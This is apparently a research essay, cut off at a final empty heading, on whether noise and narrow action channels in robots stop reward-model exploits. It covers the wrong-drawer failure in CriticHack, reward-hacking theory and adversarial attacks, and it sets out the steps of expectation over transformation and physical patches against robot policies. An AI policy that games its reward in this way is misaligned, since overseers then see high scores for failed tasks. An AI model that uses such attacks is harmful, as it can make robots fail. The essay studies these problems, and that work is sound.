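# Do noisy, low-bandwidth action channels filter out reward-model exploits or only select the robust ones?

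## Reward-model exploits, noise and narrow action channels

A reward model is a neural network trained to score behaviour. Engineers use its scores to train a policy, a second system that chooses a robot's actions. Sometimes the policy learns an exploit, which is behaviour that the reward model scores highly even though the robot has not done the intended task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In one execution the arm opened the upper drawer instead, and Robometer, the reward model under test, gave that execution as high a score as one in which the arm opened the middle drawer.

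Luo and colleagues call this a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name and the task fails. Training against Robometer made such failures more frequent, both in simulation and on a physical arm. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Robometer* that a rival reward model, RoboReward, often gave its maximum score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object.

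A program that writes text controls its output exactly, but a robot can affect the reward model's input only through its action channel, which is everything between the policy's output and that input, including motors, physics and the camera. The channel makes actions coarse and noisy, so an exploit that depends on exact control may never reach the reward model. This might shield the reward model from exploits, or it might only determine which exploits the policy ends up with.

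### Policies, rewards and adversarial examples

In reinforcement learning, a robot acts according to a policy, which maps what it senses to what it does next, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as finding the policy with the greatest expected value of Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Labelling rewards by hand takes a great deal of work and hand-written reward formulas are brittle, so robotics researchers have turned to networks that compute a reward from a video and the task instruction. RoboReward gives a whole episode a score from 1 to 5. Robometer, which Liang and colleagues trained on more than a million recordings, estimates how far the task has progressed and how likely it is that the robot has succeeded.

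Such networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the network get them wrong, often by a change too small for a person to notice. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI noted that image classifiers were still vulnerable to these attacks nearly a decade after researchers first described them, and that the attacks also work on physical objects in front of a camera.

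FAR.AI treats a reward model as a helper that the main system may exploit, and separates the main system's incentive to exploit it from its ability to do so. For a policy trained on a learned reward, it rated the incentive high and the ability medium, and acknowledged that both ratings are subjective. The incentive is inherent in the method, since training adjusts the policy to raise its score. Exploitation doesn't require cunning, because the "adversary" may just be the routine procedure that adjusts the policy's weights. An action channel doesn't change this incentive, so it can help only by reducing the ability.

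### From the policy's output to the score

In the drawer task, the policy receives images from its own two cameras and outputs a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out four of them, then the policy receives new images and outputs another sequence. An execution lasts 300 control steps, so the policy outputs 75 sequences.

A low-level controller turns each commanded movement into motor torques. In the simulated arm of *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026), the policy acts 20 times a second, while the controller recomputes the torques every 2 milliseconds. The controller therefore computes torques 25 times for each command from the policy, and the simulator caps each torque at the joint's limit.

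The motors also add errors, because gears have play and joints give way under load. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), the training simulator models the small servo motors with friction, a delay of up to four steps, and a 3% chance at each control step that a command gets lost. Hardware also ages. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) deals with robots that respond to the same command with less movement, more delay or more noise than during training.

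The gripper then either catches the drawer handle or slides off it, and many different arm movements leave the drawer open by the same amount. The drawer's final position therefore doesn't reflect small differences between those movements, even if nothing in the robot is random.

A third camera, separate from the policy's two, films the scene for the reward model. Robometer receives frames from only eight of the 300 steps, about one every 43 steps. Liang and colleagues shrank their training images to 240 pixels on the shorter side. Robometer turns the eight frames into a single number, the probability of success at the last frame, which the training algorithm of Luo and colleagues receives only after the 75th decision.

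The arm's joints supply far fewer numbers than the video frames contain. Eight colour frames of 240 by 320 pixels hold about 1.8 million values, and an attacker who could set each of them freely would have enormous room to mislead the network. Luo and colleagues used a Franka Research 3 arm for their hardware test, which has seven joints, according to Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026). Over 300 steps, seven joints give 2,100 numbers. Much of the picture, such as the wall and the body of the cabinet, hardly depends on them.

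### Execution noise, exploration noise and camera noise

Execution noise is random error between the commanded action and what happens. It is present both in training on a real robot and in deployment. Its size depends a good deal on what one measures. An earlier German edition of Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* lists the arm's repeatability, its ability to return to the same point, as better than ±0.1 mm. *APEX* (2026) reports a gap of 51.55 milliradians between the joint movements a policy intended and those the robot executed. If all of that error were in one shoulder joint, the hand of a Franka arm stretched to its full reach of 855 mm would be 44 mm off.

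These figures come from different set-ups and do not contradict each other. An arm can miss its target by centimetres in the same way every time. A correction method in *APEX* halved the gap, so part of the error was probably consistent. A policy that trains on the same arm can learn to compensate for consistent error. Only the random remainder counts as execution noise, so any protection that noise gives a reward model depends on that remainder rather than on the total error. On a good laboratory arm, the remainder may be small.

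Exploration noise is randomness that engineers add to the policy's own choices in training so that it tries new behaviour. The drawer policy turns random numbers into a movement in five steps, and Luo and colleagues added a little fresh randomness at each step. Engineers usually reduce or remove exploration noise afterwards. (Luo and colleagues kept it in their main evaluation, then repeated part of the test with the policy's standard procedure.)

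Camera noise is random error in the image, such as grain, flicker or a change in exposure. It can alter the score without moving anything in the room. Experiments can also separate it from errors in the robot's movement. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* injects errors only into the motors and joints and leaves the camera images clean, although they do show the arm in a slightly different position.

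Exploits differ in how much error they tolerate. A narrow exploit works only if the actions are almost exactly right, while a broad one, also called robust in the literature, still works when actions, viewpoint or lighting vary. Suppose a robot could earn a high score by holding its gripper at one exact angle, where a reflection confuses the reward model. Execution noise would make this exploit fail on most attempts, lowering its average score, and camera noise might also disrupt it. Neither kind of noise would do much to prevent the upper-drawer failure. Luo and colleagues count a wrong-object failure only when that drawer opens more than 20 mm further, which is about two hundred times the arm's rated repeatability error, and a drawer that far open still looks open in a grainy image.

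Reward models' training data can also include noise. Liang and colleagues produced some of Robometer's failure examples by replaying successful demonstrations in a simulator with random error added to every action. These failures tend to look clumsy, so they do little to teach a reward model to give a low score to a robot that smoothly opens the wrong drawer.

### Noise is not bandwidth

Bandwidth measures how many distinguishable outcomes the policy can choose among, in bits per step or per episode. Noise lowers it by making some outcomes indistinguishable, but a noisy channel can still have high bandwidth. A robot arm that is off by a tenth of a millimetre can still pick out about 4,000 positions along a line as long as its reach. That is about 12 bits for one coordinate at one moment, and the arm chooses again many times in an episode.

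An action channel can also be narrow without being noisy. A machine with four buttons, each of which triggers a perfectly repeatable movement, has no noise and offers two bits per press. Luo and colleagues ran something close to this in a second version of their experiment. They froze the policy and trained only a selector, which picks one of 24 stored sets of starting numbers for the policy. The selector's choice carries at most 4.6 bits per episode, however precise the motors are.

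Noise removes exploits according to how precise they have to be, so a broad exploit survives however bad its consequences. Low bandwidth removes behaviour of every kind, possibly including the intended behaviour. A small set of available actions is safe if it contains no exploit. If it does contain one, a noiseless low-bandwidth channel will transmit it every time, even if the exploit is very narrow.

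### Filtering, selection and an objection to both

A channel filters out exploits if it removes them and leaves intended behaviour as the best the policy can reach. An experiment could test this by training one group of policies through a clean channel and another through a noisy or narrow one, both against the same reward model, and a third group on a true signal of task completion. If the restricted channel filters out exploits, their frequency should drop to about the level of the group trained on the true signal.

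Under the selection view, the channel removes narrow exploits and optimization finds a broad one instead. In the same experiment, narrow exploits should disappear, but exploits overall should remain more frequent than under the true signal, and the remaining ones should still work when the camera position or lighting changes. If policies learn the intended task once narrow exploits stop earning reward, the selection view is wrong.

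Both claims could be false. The restricted channel might change nothing, because the exploits that training finds were already broad. The upper-drawer case is evidence that a physical channel does not remove every exploit, but it does not show that the channel selects for robust ones. Showing that would require a case in which noise eliminated a narrow exploit and a broad one replaced it.

Much of the argument on both sides relies on physical adversarial examples, which are objects or patterns that researchers built to fool a network through a camera. Researchers often optimize the average effect of these examples over many random transformations, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). A third view holds, for three reasons, that these attacks are too unlike the training of a policy to be evidence for either filtering or selection.

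- The attackers had gradients and designed the attack. A gradient tells them, for each pixel, which change would raise the network's error. They also chose the object, and could print a pattern that no robot arm could produce by moving a drawer.
- Reward models may score whole trajectories. A pattern that fools a classifier in a single photograph might have to hold up over all eight of Robometer's frames. This varies from model to model, however: LIV, an older reward model that Luo and colleagues also tested, compares only the final frame with the instruction.
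- Policies search blindly. In the terms FAR.AI uses, an attacker with the network's weights has white-box access, while a policy in training has at most grey-box access: it submits behaviour and gets a score back. One training run in the drawer study yields 5,040 such scores.

If this view is right, the attack literature is much weaker evidence, and the question stays open until someone trains policies and checks whether they find exploits. Exploits could still be common. The view could also be wrong, since blind search on whole-video scores might find the same kinds of exploits as designed attacks.

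### Whether an exploit exists and whether training finds it

Arguments about filtering often merge two questions: whether any exploit exists within the channel's limits, and whether training will find one from a given initial policy (the policy before optimization against the reward model) in a given number of attempts.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, deal with existence. Let J₁(π) be the average score that policy π earns from the proxy, here the reward model, and J₂(π) its average value by the true standard. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

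J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, π′ scores higher on the proxy, but π scores higher on the true standard. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans only the attic scores higher on it than one that cleans the other two rooms, so the proxy and the true standard are a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal. The definition makes no assumption about how training moves through the possible policies.

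Whether a proxy can be hacked depends heavily on the set of policies considered. When the set includes every policy, randomized ones too, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, where it ranks all policies exactly as the true standard does or one of the two is constant. For any finite set of policies, some non-trivial unhackable pair of proxy and true standard exists. A channel that limits the policy to a short list of fixed behaviours could therefore make filtering possible, though nothing guarantees that any actual reward model belongs to such a pair. Execution noise helps less, because the theorem already allows for actions with random outcomes and so applies to a noisy arm too. One should not read too much into this, because the definition counts even the slightest reversal in ranking as hackable and does not measure how much harm it does.

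Luo and colleagues give a way to think about the other question, which is one of reachability. Suppose that training maximizes the average score minus β times a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀. The best policy then produces an execution τ, with score r(τ), in proportion to

π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β).

Training of this kind reweights what the initial policy already does. An exploit that π₀ never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. One that π₀ produces once in 10,000 executions would more likely than not be absent from 5,040 attempts. The upper-drawer failure was far more common, since the initial policy already committed the wrong-object failure in about one execution in seven. Luo and colleagues caution that full fine-tuning also creates new behaviour, so the formula is an approximation and training is not strictly limited to what the initial policy already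 does.

Protection lasts longer when no exploit fits through the channel than when training merely missed one, because even a better optimizer can't find an exploit that doesn't fit. If one does fit, the protection may end when somebody trains for longer, explores more widely or starts from another policy. A designed physical attack can show that an exploit exists, but it is little evidence of whether a policy would find it during training. A training run that ends well shows only that this run did not find an exploit.

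## The case that physical limits filter exploits out

Physical limits may filter out exploits because intended behaviour tends to tolerate more error than exploits do. Engineers pick tasks that a robot can do despite its errors, and a drawer counts as open whether it has come out 15 cm or 16. A neural network's mistakes often depend on finer detail, such as an exact pattern of pixel values. If the action channel blurs that detail, the intended behaviour still earns a high score on most attempts, while a narrow exploit does so only occasionally. Training should therefore favour the intended behaviour, and may never settle on the exploit, because a success that the robot can't repeat gives the training algorithm little to reinforce.

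On this view, the reward model doesn't need repair because the robot can't reliably exploit its mistakes. The evidence is mostly indirect, and some of it is old. It comes from photographs of adversarial images, noise added to video games, and robot controllers evolved in simulators.

### Photographs and road signs

Most early work on adversarial examples assumed that the attacker could give the network a digital file and control every pixel. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, instead gave the network phone photographs of printed images. They altered pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, to fool a classifier called Inception v3. They limited the change to each pixel, with limits ranging from 2 to 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. They printed the results on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand under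 normal indoor lighting, and cropped the pictures out automatically. Each experiment used 102 images.

Their measure was the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that stop working once the image has gone through the printer and the camera. Let C(X) be 1 if the network classifies image X correctly and 0 if it doesn't, let X′ be the altered version of X, and let T(X′) be the photograph of it. Then

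d = Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X′)] · C(T(X′)) / Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X′)],

where both sums run over all the images. The denominator counts the images that the network got right before the alteration and wrong after it. The numerator counts how many of those it got right again from the photograph.

The destruction rate on randomly chosen images ranged from 12.5% to 90.3%, depending on how the researchers had computed the alteration. Their crudest method moves every pixel once, by the full permitted amount, in the direction that raises the network's error. At the largest setting, photography stopped only 12.5% of these attacks. Their most refined method takes many small steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Photography stopped between 72.2% and 90.3% of these attacks. At one setting, the network classified none of the refined method's images correctly from the files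 but 69.6% correctly from photographs, close to the 76.5% it got right from photographs of unaltered pictures.

So the finely tuned attacks were more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues also tested attacks that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence as digital files, before being photographed. For both of the methods that work in small steps, photography destroyed more of these confident attacks than of the attacks on randomly chosen images, at every setting. The researchers suggest that the extra confidence came from subtle adjustments between pixels, which photography destroyed. This supports the filtering view, since it suggests that optimizing harder against an exact input produces attacks that a physical channel destroys more easily.

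The type of distortion also mattered. When the researchers applied distortions digitally, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 20% of the attacks, even for the most refined method. Blur, random noise and image compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the attacks that used small steps. A channel that loses detail therefore protects the network far better than one that only changes brightness or contrast.

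Kurakin and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from their results, stressing how many attacks had survived. With the crude method at its largest setting, an attacker could expect the network to misclassify about two thirds of the photographed images. They regarded their figures as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because they had not accounted for the camera when computing the alterations.

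A moving camera might disrupt an attack more than a camera held still over a page. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made this argument for self-driving cars in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. A car approaching a stop sign films it from many distances and angles, and a pattern that works from one position may fail from the others. The researchers attacked YOLO, a network that locates and names the objects in a picture, and allowed much larger changes to the image than usual. They then printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m.

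The destruction rate rose from 32% at the shorter distance to 86% at the longer one for one attack on YOLO, and from 51% to 93% for another. For an attack on a separate traffic-sign classifier, it fell from 70% to 22%. The researchers attribute this to that attack's coarser pattern, which a camera can pick up from further away. The YOLO figures at 1.5 m need some care, because at that distance YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs, which left few detections for an attack to disrupt.

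Lu and colleagues then fixed altered, poster-sized signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames, which the researchers attributed to ordinary error, and recognized it in all the others. A car that took a majority vote over recent frames would have stopped. The researchers left open whether anyone could build a pattern that works from most positions, but thought adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could.

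Three of the four researchers published contrary evidence within months. In December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported a method that fooled YOLO and a second detector and also produced physical objects that worked. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already described 3D-printed objects that fooled a classifier across a wide range of views.

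These early tests are dated, but they support the narrower claim that a physical channel destroys many attacks that weren't designed to pass through it. A policy trained on a real robot, however, is scored only after its actions have passed through the motors and the camera, so training never rewards it for an attack that the channel destroys. This steers the policy away from fragile exploits, but it also means that any exploit it learns has already survived the channel. The advantage of a moving camera may not carry over either, because if the reward model's camera is on a tripod, the picture varies only with the lighting and the robot's own movements.

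### Noise in video games and simulated robots

Video games allow a cleaner test of noise on the action side, because the experimenter can set its level exactly. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) studies a collection of Atari 2600 games that researchers use to test learning programs. Almost all the games were deterministic, meaning that each started in the same state and the same joystick moves always led to the same result. A program could therefore score highly by memorizing one good sequence of moves, without reacting to the screen.

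To show how well this works, they tested the Brute, a program that records every sequence it has tried, replays the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move in search of a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of its day in 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. In their experiments, the game had a 25% chance at every time step of ignoring the program's new command and repeating the previous action. In robot terms this is execution noise, and it was present during both training and scoring. They compared the Brute with DQN, a learning algorithm that chooses each action from what is currently on the screen. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames.

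| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute, which memorizes moves, outscored DQN, which responds to the screen, until noise reversed the ranking. The Brute lost about 96% of its score in Asterix and about 90% in Space Invaders, while DQN's scores barely changed. This is close to what the filtering view predicts for a robot, which is that a brittle strategy loses its advantage while a flexible one keeps nearly all of its value.

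The Brute, though, earned its points by the rules of the game rather than by exploiting a faulty reward, so the experiment doesn't show that noise penalizes anything other than reliance on precision. Machado and colleagues also mention that in some games a program can maximize its score by repeating a loop of small rewards and ignoring what human players would regard as the point of the game. Such a loop doesn't require exact timing, so sticky actions might leave it intact.

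Atari games also provide a real exploit whose failure rate has been measured. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks with an evolution strategy, a method that needs no gradients. It makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, plays one episode with each, and forms the next network as a weighted average of the 50 that scored best. One network trained this way found a bug in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. After finishing the first level, it jumped around seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers didn't know, the game didn't move on to the second level, the platforms started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million.

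The bug worked in 8 of 30 evaluation runs. The same network played every run, and only the starting conditions differed, because each run began with up to 30 idle steps. After that the network had exact control, since the researchers didn't use sticky actions. Machado and colleagues had already warned that random starts leave a program free to exploit bugs through perfectly timed moves, and had named Q\*bert as a game where this can happen. If a small disturbance at the start spoiled most attempts, noise at every step would probably have spoiled more, although nobody in either study tested this on the bug.

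A 73% failure rate did not filter the exploit out, because its average score was still far above the next best result the method found. The best of the three Q\*bert training runs averaged 263,242 points, which is about what eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would give. That is about sixteen times the second-best run's average of 16,673. Noise would have had to cut the exploit's success rate to less than about one attempt in sixty before the second-best training run had the higher average.

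Unreliable exploits are less of a threat to reward models for robots, because their scores have a ceiling. Robometer's estimate of success can't exceed 1. If an exploit works 27% of the time and scores near zero otherwise, it averages roughly 0.27. A policy that does the task properly half the time, and gets credit for it, earns more. So a moderately unreliable exploit that would have won easily in Q\*bert can lose to intended behaviour on a robot. The ceiling helps less early in training, when the policy rarely completes the task, and it doesn't help against an exploit that works every time.

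Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe a second Q\*bert exploit that looks much less delicate. The player waits until an enemy is right beside it, then jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows. The player loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra one, so the network kept repeating the cycle instead of finishing the level. The researchers didn't measure how much noise this cycle tolerates. If it tolerates a fair amount, sticky actions could stop the network from exploiting the blinking-platform bug but not from repeating this cycle.

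Noise can also create exploits. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved neural networks in a simulator to make a wheeled robot either avoid obstacles or approach a lamp, then loaded them onto the real robot. For each task, they ran evolution five times at each of three simulated noise levels: none, the level measured on the robot, and double that level. With no noise, one controller learned to circle the room by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off its circuit and hit things. With double noise, one controller came to depend on the noise. When the robot faced the lamp, its two light sensors were lit too weakly to drive it forwards, but random error in the simulator kept pushing the readings over the threshold. The real sensors were steadier, so the robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed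 into the rear wall. Behaviour in simulation and reality matched best at the measured noise level, with average marks of about 8 out of 10 against 5.4 to 6.8 for the other settings, though Jakobi and colleagues gave these marks by eye and each average came from only five runs. An engineer who adds extra noise in simulation to keep a policy away from exploits likewise risks getting a policy that depends on the noise.

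### Inputs that a robot can produce

Another argument for filtering doesn't depend on noise at all. It concerns which of a reward model's mistakes a robot could ever run into.

Alignment researchers have debated how accurate a reward needs to be, and on which inputs. On one view, inputs missing from the training data fall into two kinds. Some would appear only if somebody searched for them, such as a sequence of flashing lights and clicks that leaves the viewer wanting to kick puppies. Others arise all the time but nobody happened to collect them, such as a new series of knitting lessons. On this view, a reward has to be right about the inputs the world ordinarily produces, and its mistakes on inputs that would only be found by searching matter far less.

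This argument applies well to robots, because a robot's arm can produce only a tiny fraction of the videos that a reward model could receive. Some eight-frame patterns of coloured specks would surely earn a perfect score, but an arm pulling at a drawer will not produce them. Tests that let an attacker set every pixel therefore overstate the danger from a policy.

Physical limits don't remove the problem of reward-model exploits, because some of the model's mistakes concern ordinary inputs. Researchers in this debate used the example of an AI that is supposed to stay near a diamond, but whose reward goes wrong once it has hidden the diamond from the scoring system. Hiding an object doesn't require an unusual input, and neither does opening the upper drawer instead of the middle one.

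The opposing position is that even this is too much to require of the reward. Training changes a policy only through the scores of trajectories that occur. If the reward model would give a perfect score to a trajectory that never happens, that score has no effect, so nobody needs a guarantee that covers every possible input.

As a description of training from scores, this seems right, and it greatly reduces what the reward model must get right. But many errors can still occur on real experience. A reward model might regularly mistake cubic zirconia for diamond, or return nonsense for a few minutes because its software has frozen. The policy also changes which trajectories occur. If it earns a high score for opening the wrong drawer, it will open that drawer more often, and the reward model's mistake about the drawer will affect a larger share of its experience.

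Some researchers also expect exploits to multiply as the space of possible actions grows. They picture the intended behaviour as a local optimum of the reward, where small changes lower the score but a higher score exists elsewhere. Training starts near that optimum, and engineers try to block the ways out. Added action dimensions, longer tasks and richer surroundings all open more ways out, until nobody can block them all. If this is right, a low-bandwidth policy that can only choose among a few movements should be much easier to contain than a software agent that can write and run any program.

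This is probably the best reason to think that a narrow channel helps even without noise. However, the argument is about software agents and isn't backed by measurements. An ordinary robot arm may not be narrow enough to benefit, since the roughly 2,100 joint positions in a drawer episode still form a high-dimensional space. The argument also separates exploits that depend on one peculiar set of moves, as in the early Atari cases, from general strategies that are the highest-scoring behaviour available, and it puts the recent exploits of leading language models in the second group. Shrinking the action space reduces the number of exploits, but a policy can still exploit the reward model if one remains.

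### What the filtering view has to show

That noise hurts narrow exploits is well supported. The filtering view also needs a second claim, that no broad exploit outscores the intended behaviour. Let R(b) be the average score that behaviour b earns through the channel, with all the noise included, and let b\* be the best intended behaviour that the policy can carry out. Filtering requires

R(b\*) > R(b) for every exploit b that the channel allows.

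The inequality is hard to establish because it must hold for every exploit. A single reliable exploit refutes it, even if a hundred others fail through a noisy arm. The upper-drawer failure is an obvious candidate. Even if it only ties with the correct execution, filtering would fail, because training would not favor the right drawer.

An engineer could check this claim directly on a very narrow channel. A selector with 24 stored options allows only 24 choices from any starting position, so the engineer could run each one many times and compare its average reward-model score with how often the robot completes the task. A full arm has far too many possible behaviours to test this way, but a person could steer it through likely mistakes, such as handling the wrong object, stopping halfway or blocking the camera, and see whether any of them scores as well as the finished task. This would catch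 the obvious exploits but could miss others. Adding noise can't replace the check, because enough noise also prevents the robot from opening the right drawer.

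## The case that physical limits only select robust exploits

The selection view holds if even one exploit scores as well through the channel as the intended behaviour does, and the training method favours that exploit over more fragile ones. Most of the evidence for this view comes from attempts to fool image classifiers through a camera. Early attacks often failed when the camera moved, so researchers began including that movement in the optimization.

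### Averaging over viewpoints

In 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that a pattern which fools a network from one position will fail from most others. Anish Athalye and three colleagues replied the same year in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They agreed that standard attacks fail when the angle or lighting changes, but said this was because the attacker had optimized the pattern for one fixed image. That optimization did not favour patterns that also worked from other positions.

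Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for one pattern that works on average over many random views. It chooses x′ to maximize

E_{t∼T} [ log P(y | t(x′)) ], subject to E_{t∼T} [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε.

Here x is the object's original surface colouring and x′ the altered one. Each transformation t, such as a particular camera angle and brightness, is drawn from a distribution T. The classifier receives the picture t(x′) and assigns probability P(y | t(x′)) to y, the wrong label the attacker wants. E is the average over random draws of t. The function d measures how different the altered and original objects look in the same view, and ε limits that difference. In practice the researchers replaced the limit with a penalty, subtracting from the objective λ times the average difference.

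Suppose the object is a model turtle and the wrong label is "rifle". One step of the optimization then goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of 40 random transformations, each with its own rotation, camera distance, background and so on. To save time, it may reuse up to 80% of the previous batch.
2. It renders the turtle once for each transformation. For a fixed pose, every pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of pixels in the colouring plus a constant, so the program can calculate exactly how each colour value affects the picture.
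3. For each picture, it calculates which small change to the colouring would raise the log-probability of "rifle" after the penalty. It averages these 40 gradients.
4. It changes the colouring slightly in the direction of the average, and resets any colour value that has left the printable range.

A change that helps from one angle and hurts from the others mostly cancels out in the average, while one that helps from nearly every angle builds up over many steps.

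Athalye and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet images with simulated distortions, on ten simulated 3D objects, and on two objects from a colour 3D printer. They used 20 randomly chosen wrong labels for each simulated object. For each printed object, they walked around it and took 100 photographs of it.

| Test | Altered items | Views of each | Classified as the attacker's label | Classified correctly |
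|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images, simulated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 3D objects, simulated | 200 | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle ("rifle") | 1 | 100 | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball ("espresso") | 1 | 100 | 59% | 10% |

The classifier recognized unaltered prints of both objects every time. The simulated 3D results varied a lot between objects, and only two objects were printed, but those two are enough to refute the claim that changing the viewpoint always defeats an attack.

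The researchers needed only a rough model of the physical world. Their printer reproduced colours badly, so they treated colour error as a random transformation, along with camera noise and lighting that could halve or double the brightness. Patterns that worked under these simulated distortions also worked through the real physical channel.

However, making an attack robust to a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the object. By the paper's measure, the simulated 3D objects needed an average colour change about a hundred times that of the flat images. If the range is too wide, no attack exists. The paper gives the example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which erases the attacker's pattern.

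### Stickers, patches and randomized defences

Other groups soon reported similar results with simpler materials. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They also optimized for an average over viewing conditions, but drew some of those conditions from real photographs taken at various distances and angles, because simulated distortions can miss physical effects. The stickers worked in all the stationary test images and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car driving towards the sign. They concluded that future defences "should not rely on physical sources of noise as protection" against such attacks.

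The experiment gave the attackers several advantages. They had built the classifier and had full access to it, and they cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With a partly random crop, the success rate fell to about 70%. The classifier also didn't have to find the sign in the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that Lu and colleagues then tested the stickers on leading object detectors, which do have to find the sign, and the stickers did not fool them. Eykholt and colleagues responded with an improved version that attacked the detector YOLO.

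In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a variant of EOT to design a printed sticker that makes a classifier label a scene "toaster". They averaged over background images as well as the sticker's position, size and rotation, so the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. A classifier that had identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence once the sticker lay beside the banana. The sticker worked less well on a phone app whose network the researchers hadn't used in the design, and fooled the app only when the sticker filled a large part of the picture.

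Some engineers have also added randomness as a defence, because random operations inside a network can obscure the gradient an attacker needs. But Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that researchers found ways around several defences of this general kind shortly after a leading conference accepted them in 2018. Athalye and colleagues explain that random changes to the input give little security because an attacker who knows the kind of randomness can average over it, just as with camera angles.

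### Attacks on robot policies

Unlike an image classifier, a robot sees the result of each action before choosing the next, which might let it recover from an attack. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this on a simulated racing car in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*. They placed a grey pattern of 25 by 30 pixels at a fixed spot in the scene. To design the pattern, they trained a second network to predict how the scene would change after each action, then used its gradients to find a pattern that would steer the car to a chosen place over 25 time steps. The car reached the place, though not at quite the right angle, while random patterns hardly affected it. The attack weakened when part of the pattern was out of view.

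Researchers have recently attacked vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed a patch using one such model and tested it on others in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They also optimized the patch's average effect over random positions, skews and rotations. The patch reduced one target model's success rate from 98.25% to 5.75%, but it reduced the success rate of π0, a model with a very different design, only from 92% to 86%.

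π0 was much less safe in a test a year later. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimized a square patch on a policy called FastWAM, averaging over random rotation, brightness and contrast. They then placed the patch, which was 25 cm wide, under an object that the robot had to handle. The table gives the average success rate over 400 simulated episodes per policy and condition, with the patch designed using cosine distance, the better known of two standard measures.

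| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 26% |

The random patch, a control, accounts for about half of FastWAM's loss, so part of the damage came from having an unfamiliar square on the table. For the other four policies, which were not used to design the patch, optimizing the patch accounts for most of the loss. Liu and colleagues also found that printed versions of their patches disrupted a real robot.

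Two other attacks require the attacker to know less. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed a fixed patch from only the first part of a robot's movement, and it reduced task success in simulation and on real robots. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an attack that aims to make a robot take an action chosen by the attacker. One version uses the policy's gradients, and another uses only its output actions.

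Nine years after the dispute over stop signs, attackers can still design patterns that survive changes in viewpoint, and they now use them against whole sequences of robot actions. But most of the detailed figures come from simulators, and the attacks targeted policies rather than reward models. These attacks mostly tried to make a robot fail, whereas a reward-model exploit has to raise a particular score. That is more like getting a turtle classified as a rifle than getting it classified as anything but a turtle.

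### From EOT to training a policy

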